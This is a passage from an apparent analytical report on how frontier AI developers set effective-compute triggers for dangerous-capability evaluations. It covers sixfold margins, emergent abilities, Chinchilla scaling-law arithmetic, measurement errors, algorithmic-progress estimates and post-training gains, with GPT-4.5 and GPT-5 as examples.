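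Tests during training can also delay the run. If the developer pauses training while the evaluators work, expensive chips stand idle or have to switch to other jobs. The developer can avoid the pause by leaving more room between the test and the danger point, but that requires a wider safety margin or more frequent tests.

A wider margin means more false alarms. With a sixfold margin, a model sets off the alarm at 16.7 percent of the dangerous level, and with a twelvefold margin at 8.3 percent. At the growth rates above, a twelvefold margin would set off the alarm 9 to 11 months before the trend reached the dangerous level. Some of that time is useful for building safeguards, but a company that has to pause well before there is real danger will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

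Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model reached the alert threshold before stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether its tests had been too conservative, meaning that their safety margin was wider than sixfold. If they had been, and the model was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. Such a false alarm would be expensive, but Anthropic would at least have to explain publicly why it was changing the threshold.

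No developer has published a derivation of the number six. Anthropic gave a reason for making the margin larger than the interval, but did not explain why it chose six for the margin and four for the interval. Neither Google nor NAVER gave a reason for its sixfold interval. Google's framework lists Anthropic's policy among the work that informed it, so Google may have taken the number from Anthropic's margin and used it for the interval as well, but this is only a guess.

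Six is also a wide interval to leave unexplained. It is three times OpenAI's multiple at the time, and evaluators must rely on a forecast across most of an order of magnitude. A Google DeepMind employee who responded to Stein-Perlman did not explain the number, but defended the framework's caution about firm commitments. The company wanted to try the framework first because the science was young, and it was already running dangerous-capability tests on its Gemini models.

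A better defence of six is that a sixfold trigger can supplement regular scheduled tests. If evaluators already test every quarter, the trigger only has to catch new generations, and a tenfold jump will set off a sixfold trigger as surely as a twofold one. This defence works for NAVER's rule, whose quarterly cycle covered frontier systems as a whole. It works less well for Google's, because the three-month clause referred to fine-tuning progress and did not clearly cover a new pretraining run. Neither company's schedule would have helped much in the 100-day run above, where a quarterly test might not come until day 90.

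Google later dropped the number but kept the idea behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses developers' published policies, quotes a newer version of Google's framework that allows the company to test more often or move its alert thresholds if the pace of progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. Those are the right two things to adjust, but the assessment gave Google only 10 percent for evaluation frequency because the company described neither the buffer nor what determines how often it tests. Without a value for *b*, nobody outside Google can work out whether a given interval is short enough.

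### Does danger rise smoothly with compute?

The arithmetic so far holds only if a model at a sixth of the dangerous level already shows some sign of the dangerous ability. If the ability appears all at once, a model could show no sign of it on any warning test at 99 units and be dangerous at 100. A wider margin would not help, because there would be nothing for the tests to detect.

Researchers have argued about such abilities since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which language models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. They called these abilities emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly as developers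 scale up.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact-match scores can jump while the probability of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 1 percent of the time. That rises to 12 percent at 90 percent per token, 36 percent at 95 percent, and 82 percent at 99 percent. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from a smooth law for individual tokens, and shows that longer answers make the jump sharper.

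This explanation is only partly reassuring for a safety evaluator. A computer attack with 20 steps may fail if one step is wrong, so the victim is harmed only if the whole attack succeeds, and that success rate is the score that jumps. The smooth score, success per step, is useful if evaluators know in advance to track it, since a rise from 80 to 90 percent would warn them while the full attack still usually failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that focusing on smooth measures may rely on hindsight, because people often find the right one only after the jump.

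The same paper makes the fullest case that large surprises are rare. One study it cites predicted scores on broad sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Another predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one point from runs with a twentieth of the compute. Individual tasks were less predictable, but most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. The paper identifies only a few cases in which scores went from chance to above 90 percent in one step. Its two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of reasoning about past decisions, each came with roughly ten times the compute or more.

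This evidence supports having a trigger, since the worst surprises came with large increases in compute, but it less clearly supports a multiple of six. An error of 20 points on a broad benchmark could determine whether a model sets off an alert, and dangerous-capability tests are usually narrower than the benchmarks in these studies. The authors conclude that less predictable progress requires a wider safety margin. They also note that most studies of sudden abilities hold the prompts and tools fixed, so better elicitation might reveal larger jumps.

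Later experiments suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As size increased, the most common score jumped at a certain point, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone could not explain it.

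They found a similar split in larger language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters and, 80 times, reset its last layer and retrained it on data that included exam questions. With one mixture of training data, some versions scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model three times as large scored about 25 percent or higher in every run. The difference came largely from learning to answer in the required format, which is very different from learning to build a weapon.

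If dangerous skills behave this way, the worst case for a trigger is worse than the formula implies. A developer could test one model, find that it lacks a skill, and then train another with the same compute that happens to acquire it. Effective compute would hardly have risen, so no multiple, however small, would trigger a new test. A developer can guard against this by evaluating every new pretraining run, whatever its size.

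Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during a training run. They tested models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten random starting points, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so a jump late in training took about 1 percent more compute. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned them, but the timing varied randomly.

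The leaps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. When Baherwani and colleagues copied a few attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a leap into the one just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This suggests that the earlier model lacked only a small component. But evaluators could not use this method as an early warning, because they would need the later model to know which patterns to copy.

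These are tiny models doing tasks with one-word answers, whereas a serious attack requires many skills. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that a model that suddenly gained one skill would therefore still be limited by the others. That is reasonable while the model lacks several of the skills it needs. But if it lacks only one, suddenly gaining that skill would give it everything it needs, and a test that scores only the whole task would show no progress until then. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing each stage of a dangerous task separately and setting the alert threshold where the model still fails only one or two stages.

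Shorter intervals also make it easier to tell smooth growth from a jump. A smooth rise can look like a jump when researchers have only a handful of measurements across many orders of magnitude of compute. A sixfold interval gives a developer little more than one measurement per order of magnitude, while a twofold interval gives more than three. A developer that uses a wider interval therefore relies more on smooth growth but collects less evidence of whether its own models grow smoothly.

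## Measuring a sixfold rise in effective compute

A developer can count the operations in a training run but must estimate effective compute by comparison with a baseline method. Anyone judging a sixfold trigger therefore needs to know which baseline the developer chose, what text it tested the models on, and how it extended results from small models to large ones.

### The procedure

The simplest measure of a pretrained model is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means the model is better at predicting the next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

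With that measure, the calculation has six steps:

1. Fix a baseline method, including the architecture, the mix of training data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text.
2. Train a series of small models with this method, using different amounts of compute.
3. Fit a scaling law to the results. This is a formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute.
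4. Measure the new model's loss on the same held-out text, which none of the models saw in training.
5. Find the compute at which the formula gives that loss. This is the new model's effective compute.
6. Divide it by the effective compute of the reference model, measured in the same way.

Suppose the developer trained its reference model by the baseline method with 10²⁴ operations, so its effective compute is also 10²⁴. Training the new model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the baseline method would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ to reach the same loss. Effective compute therefore rose sixfold, with a factor of three from extra compute and a factor of two from better methods. This would set off a sixfold trigger based on effective compute, but not one based on raw compute.

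If the baseline wastes half its compute at every scale, the effective compute of both models doubles and the multiple between them stays the same. But if the baseline wastes a larger share of its compute at large scale than at small scale, the multiple comes out too high.

### What the frameworks specify

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had not improved. The company planned to track it by measuring growth in a model's capabilities, for example through cross-entropy loss on a test set. This is close to the procedure above, but Anthropic did not name a baseline or a test set.

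In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from *K* times the training compute. It planned to measure this during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets, such as coding and science, that were relevant to its capability thresholds. The 2023 definition had included fine-tuning, which version 2.2 covered in the separate six-month clause. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

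The later version suits a safety trigger better because it concentrates on skills related to the risks, but the result now depends on how the domains are weighted. Suppose a new model's effective compute is 10 times the reference on code and twice the reference on science. If the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, the multiple is 4.5. If code counts three times as much as science, the multiple is 6.7, and a sixfold trigger fires. A developer should fix the domain weights before it trains the model. It could also let the trigger fire when any single domain reaches six times the reference, so that slow progress in science doesn't offset a large gain in coding.

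In its 2024 framework, Google defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Google did not specify in the definition what text or tasks it would use to measure effective compute.

### A worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted this formula to the losses:

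L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.937. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, or 5.9 × 10²³.

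To increase compute sixfold, the developer can multiply both *N* and *D* by the square root of six, about 2.45. The model then has 171 billion parameters and is trained on 3.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.062 and 0.127, and the predicted loss is 1.879, a fall of 0.058 or 3 percent. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.3 percent.

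Under this formula, a loss of 1.937 for the reference model and 1.879 for the new one means a sixfold rise in effective compute, whether the new model used six times the compute or better methods.

Scaling model size and data together keeps the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the exponents for size and data are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio hardly changes as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best model size, which came out proportional to compute raised to the power 0.46, 0.49 or 0.50. With six times the compute, the best model is therefore 2.3 to 2.45 times as large, which accounts for Google's rough conversion of a sixfold rise into a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had an exponent of 0.73,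 which would have made the model 3.7 times larger.

Google added that effective compute has no direct relationship to model size. A developer that finds a better training method can raise effective compute sixfold without adding parameters, so an outsider can't use model size to check whether the trigger has been met.

### How small errors change the multiple

The curve is very flat near the example, so a small error in the measured loss causes a large error in the estimated compute. If the developer measures the new model's loss as 1.889 instead of 1.879, the formula gives a multiple of 4.2. If it measures 1.869, the multiple is 8.6. An error of 0.01, about half a percent of the loss, changes the multiple by a factor of about 1.4.

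The reference model's measured loss may also be wrong. If both measurements are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, a true sixfold rise can appear as anything from a 3.2-fold to an 11-fold rise. If both are off in the same direction, the errors mostly cancel and the result lies between 5.5 and 6.6. This is a good reason to keep the reference model and retest it alongside the new one, with the same text and software, instead of relying on a loss measured months earlier.

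The problem is worse for larger models. For a reference model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the formula predicts that a sixfold rise in compute lowers loss by only 0.029, half as much as before. An error of 0.01 in the new model's loss would change the multiple by a factor of about two.

The fitted constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got different constants:

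L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, which the original team confirmed. For Chinchilla, rounding alone raises the calculated loss from 1.921 to 1.937, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 times the compute. The new fit also has limits, because Besiroglu and colleagues had to read each loss from the colour of a point on the chart, with a precision of about 0.01.

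Increasing compute sixfold lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.058 under the original formula but by only 0.043 under the refitted one. A developer that measured a fall of 0.058 would therefore report a 6-fold increase in effective compute with the original constants and a 13-fold increase with the refitted ones.

Comparing Chinchilla with an earlier model, Gopher, shows how this could affect a trigger. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same amount of compute but divided it differently between parameters and tokens, so a trigger based on raw compute would not fire. With 20 tokens per parameter as the baseline, Chinchilla's effective compute is about 4 times Gopher's under the original formula, which is borderline for a fourfold trigger, and 2.3 times under the refitted formula, which is well short of it. Chinchilla did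 improve on Gopher, scoring 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

A developer can allow for these errors by testing before the measured rise reaches six. If its measurements could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, it has to test at a measured rise of about 4.2 to be sure of catching every true sixfold rise. It should also publish the multiple as a range, because a single figure of 5.7 would seem to show that the trigger had not been reached, when the true value could easily be 7.

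### Estimates of algorithmic progress

A developer with its own scaling law can measure effective compute directly. Outsiders usually can't, so they estimate raw compute and multiply it by the gain they expect from better algorithms. Researchers disagree widely about the size of that gain.

The basic method is to choose a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. But the result depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that Hernandez and Brown's estimates of the pace might vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult target. Early methods can reach an easy target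 by using more compute, so the gain from later methods looks smaller.

For language models, the usual figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who analysed hundreds of past models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found a gain of 2.83-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The main difficulty with historical data is separating the effects of better methods and larger computers, because developers adopted both at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

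Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them by looking at families of models that share one training method. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C*, and related it to training compute *F*:

C = k log F + b

Models within a family differ only in compute, so the slope gives *k*, which measures how much extra compute raises capability. *k* was then used to calculate *b*, the quality of the algorithms, for every other model. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

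The central estimate depends on just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The original Llama models gave a rate of 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gave 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

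| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image classifier, 2012 to 2019 | About 1.7x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Reaching a given level of language-model performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.83x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments and extrapolated to 2023 compute | About 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Reaching a given score across many benchmarks | About 6x (range 1x to 50x) |

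Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A benchmark score can rise because a model has learned to reason at length before it answers, but this barely changes its loss on ordinary text. A trigger based on benchmarks would therefore tend to fire earlier than one based on loss.

Suppose an outsider learns that a new model took twice the raw compute of a model that the developer fully evaluated a year earlier. If algorithms improved threefold in that year, effective compute rose sixfold. If they improved sixfold, it rose 12-fold, and the full range of estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows any increase from 2-fold to 100-fold. The outsider could not use this calculation to show that the developer had missed a required test. The estimates also describe the whole industry, and one company may have found a much better method that year, or none.

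The same uncertainty affects the choice of a multiple. Multiples were converted into months earlier using a growth rate of 15-fold to 30-fold a year, which assumes that algorithms contribute a factor of three to six. A sixfold rise would take over 13 months if that factor were 1, and about four months if it were 50.

### When the gain depends on scale

All these estimates depend on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so one that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replacing modern components with older ones to see how much compute each improvement saved. They also trained LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced.

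Most improvements individually saved less than a factor of two in compute. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted advantage over the LSTM of 21.7-fold, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. To calculate effective compute, a developer therefore has to measure the finished combination rather than multiply the gains from each new technique.

The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

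Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. They attributed 88 percent of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the more even division of compute between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, both of which matter more at large scale. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The LSTMs might also have done better with more thorough tuning at every size.

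The main consequence for a capability-jump trigger is that the measured rise in effective compute depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with ever more compute. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two.

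If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute rises after one year by about 4.1-fold on the transformer baseline and about 6.7-fold on the LSTM baseline. When the same two models are compared, a sixfold trigger would therefore fire only on the LSTM baseline.

This matters less if the reference model and its successor have similar designs. When the researchers compared a modern transformer with one that used older components, the modern version's advantage hardly changed with scale. A single multiplier may therefore work well enough between two generations of transformers but fail when a developer adopts a very different architecture, which is when the developer most needs the trigger to work. However, the study covers innovations only up to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues say the benefits of later ones, including reinforcement learning, might also depend on scale.

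A small trial can understate the benefit of a method whose gains grow with scale. If a new architecture gives a 1.5-fold gain on small models, a developer planning a run with three times the compute will expect effective compute to rise 4.5-fold. If the gain at full size is threefold, the actual rise is ninefold. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the method at several sizes to see whether the gain grows, but it still has to measure the large model during the run.

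### Practical failures and how to spot them

A measurement taken in the middle of training gives too low a multiple. Training programs usually make large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, because of this schedule, a model partway through a long run has a higher loss than one whose run was planned to end at that point. An affected model seems to be behind the forecast for most of the run and then catches up near the end. To check for this, the developer can copy the partly trained model, finish the copy's training on a shortened schedule and measure the copy instead.

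A new tokenizer can change the loss even if the model is no better or worse. If it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. In the worked example, a tokenizer that produced 1 percent fewer tokens would raise the new model's loss by about 0.019, making the sixfold rise look like a 3.2-fold rise. Developers can spot this problem when loss per token shifts without a matching shift in test scores. They can avoid it by measuring loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they compared Chinchilla with other companies' models.

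A change in the training data can be harder to see, because a model is best at predicting the kinds of text it was trained on most. If a developer adds a lot of code to the training data and the test also contains a lot of code, the multiple will overstate the general improvement. Separate results for each kind of text reveal this. Chinchilla's loss per byte was 16 percent lower than Gopher's on one collection of books but only about 4 percent lower on another. Chinchilla also did better than Jurassic-1, a model from AI21 Labs, on most of the texts that both had results for, but worse on mathematics problems and on chat logs about Ubuntu software.

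The shape of the scaling law can also change with the data and the tokenizer. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible loss, which is the part that training can remove, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Gundlach and colleagues, using different data and another tokenizer, found an exponent of −0.093. With the first exponent, a sixfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 24 percent. A developer that applied the second exponent to the same 24 percent cut would report a 19-fold increase. Each developer therefore has to fit its own scaling law instead of borrowing a published one.

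If passages from a test leak into the training data, the model may memorise them and look better than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this might exaggerate Chinchilla's lead over Gopher in predicting text, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data. They therefore gave more weight to tests where leakage was less of a concern. A sign of leakage is a large improvement on the old test but a much smaller one on text written after the training data was collected.

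At first, leakage only causes an unnecessary evaluation, but it becomes more dangerous when the affected model becomes the reference. Suppose that model's true effective compute is 10²⁴, but leaked text makes it appear to be 2 × 10²⁴. If the developer uses a clean test for the next model but keeps the old figure for the reference, the next sixfold trigger won't fire until true effective compute has risen 12-fold.

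Extrapolation beyond the fitted range is hard to avoid, because developers use small models when large ones are too expensive to train repeatedly. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different scaling formula, found that the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it in one test, and about four times as large in another. Far outside the range, the proposed formula did much better than Chinchilla's in the second test but only slightly better in the first. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that their best results did not lie on a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes, so fitting the smallest models led to different predictions from fitting the largest. A developer can check for such errors by leaving its largest baseline models out of the fit and testing whether the formula predicts their losses.

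Finally, a baseline becomes less useful as developers stop using its training method. Nobody has a reason to spend a frontier budget on an obsolete method, so the developer has to extrapolate the baseline further with each generation, and the effects of scale that Gundlach and colleagues describe build up. If the multiple changes substantially when the developer repeats the calculation with a more recent method, that is a sign of this problem.

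The developer should then change the baseline, but it could use the change to make an inconvenient multiple smaller. One safeguard is to calculate the multiple for the same pair of models on both the old and new baselines, publish both figures, and run the evaluation if either reaches six.

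## Counting gains that come after pretraining

A developer that measures effective compute from the loss of its pretrained models gets no new figure until it pretrains another model. In the meantime, it can make its existing model more capable by fine-tuning it, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, connecting it to a web browser, writing software that lets it work as an agent, or letting it think longer about each question. Counting all training operations helps only a little, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have usually been a small share of the total, and longer thinking or better agent software may need no training at all.

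### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to bring the same benefit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed it as a common unit for techniques that researchers had tried on different benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

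1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same training compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

This is the effective-compute calculation applied to a different kind of progress, so a developer can multiply the two gains. If a new model has twice the reference model's effective compute after pretraining, and a tool that the reference model lacked brings a fourfold gain, the total increase on that test is eightfold.

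The third step is the difficult one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results, which often gave them only a lower bound. In 2021, for example, Cobbe and colleagues had versions of GPT-3 write 100 answers to each of a set of math word problems. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model, called a verifier, to pick the answer most likely to be right. A small version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat the largest version without one, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26.

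Davidson and colleagues could make a point estimate where they had scores at two scales of pretraining compute. Lightman and colleagues improved the verifier in 2023 by training it on human checks of every step in a solution, rather than on the final answer alone. This added about 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher without the new method. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the new method is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

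### How large the gains are

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work, for example as an agent), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques they surveyed raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training.

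| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5x to 50x |
| Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10x |
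| LATS: agent software that tries and revises solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80x |
| Verifier | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200x |
| AlphaCode's methods for improving and selecting programs | About 6 on a programming test | About 0.45% | Under 2x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

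The headline finding concerns a fivefold gain, so it does not quite mean that most techniques would set off a sixfold trigger. The individual estimates are more worrying, because every technique that Davidson and colleagues could estimate reached about sixfold or more on at least one benchmark.

However, those are the most favourable benchmarks, and inventors tend to publish results that make their inventions look good. Toolformer did not significantly improve translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The estimate for chain of thought is probably too high, because the largest model in the comparison had trained on too little data for its size, and newer models showed much smaller gains. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single figure, but they thought the estimates together were evidence that cheap techniques can match one or two orders of magnitude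 of extra pretraining.

A gain confined to one subject is also less reassuring to a safety evaluator than to a customer. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and built an agent that could plan and carry out chemical syntheses. For an evaluator concerned with that ability, it hardly matters whether the model also became better at translation.

### Reasoning training and thinking time

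The largest single improvement since that survey came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, written almost a year later, estimates the increase in pretraining compute that would have produced the same gain. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

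Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from. A developer tracking raw compute would therefore have recorded at most a 1.2-fold increase for an improvement equivalent to about a tenfold increase.

The estimate relies on little data and on guesses about which model came from which. But the improvement was broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit. Scores barely improved on tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many hacking tasks can also be checked automatically, so reasoning training will probably help there as well.

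About half the gain came from the training and half from the extra thinking that a reasoning model does when it answers. Epoch AI inferred this from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users could run with or without extended thinking. The two parts multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold each. A developer that tested such a model with extended thinking off would measure a 3.2-fold rise, too little to set off a sixfold trigger, but with it on would measure the full tenfold rise. The rule therefore has to state how much thinking the model may do in the test, and the limit should be at least as high as any that users can buy.

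Researchers disagree about how much reasoning training can improve models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare extra training with extra thinking. He found that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much computing at run time. In general, multiplying training by some factor helps about as much as multiplying thinking time by the square root of that factor. *How well does RL scale*, an online version of the analysis, gives the example of o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The extra training was worth about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

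Ord concluded that such increases in training would soon become impractical, and that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning when models are run. Epoch AI expected high returns from reasoning methods for at least another year. If Ord is right, a growing share of progress will come from run-time computing, which counts of training operations don't include.

Reinforcement learning is at least becoming large enough to show up in a count of raw compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, reports that reinforcement learning took 17 percent of total compute in one development pipeline, excluding offline data generation. When reinforcement learning is 1 percent of the total, a tenfold increase in it raises total compute by only 9 percent. At 17 percent, the same increase raises the total about 2.5-fold. Even then, reinforcement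 learning alone would have to grow about thirtyfold to set off a sixfold trigger on raw compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A trigger that counts only raw compute can miss a more capable model, as OpenAI's 2025 releases show. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, so a sixfold trigger with GPT-4 as the reference model would have fired. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. But it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With GPT-4.5 as the reference, the multiple would therefore probably have been below one, and the trigger would not have fired.

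Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new reasoning methods could deliver the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had needed to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and no change in post-training.

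A trigger based on raw compute would also have picked out the less impressive model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. GPT-4.5 was still a real advance, and tmychow found that its scores were at least in line with the trend for its pretraining compute. So the trigger would have been right to fire for GPT-4.5, and its mistake would have been missing GPT-5.

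GPT-5 was not the only such case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so none of those would have set off a sixfold trigger based on raw compute relative to GPT-4.

A sixfold trigger based on effective compute might not have required an evaluation of GPT-5 either. Suppose GPT-5 used half as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.5, with equally good pretraining methods, and that its reasoning was worth a further factor of ten, the central estimate. Its effective compute would then be five times that of GPT-4.5, just short of the trigger. Over Epoch AI's full range of 1 to 100 for the gain from reasoning, the result could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 times. A fivefold increase would have exceeded the doubling in OpenAI's own rule, but the company had dropped that rule four months before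 GPT-5 came out.

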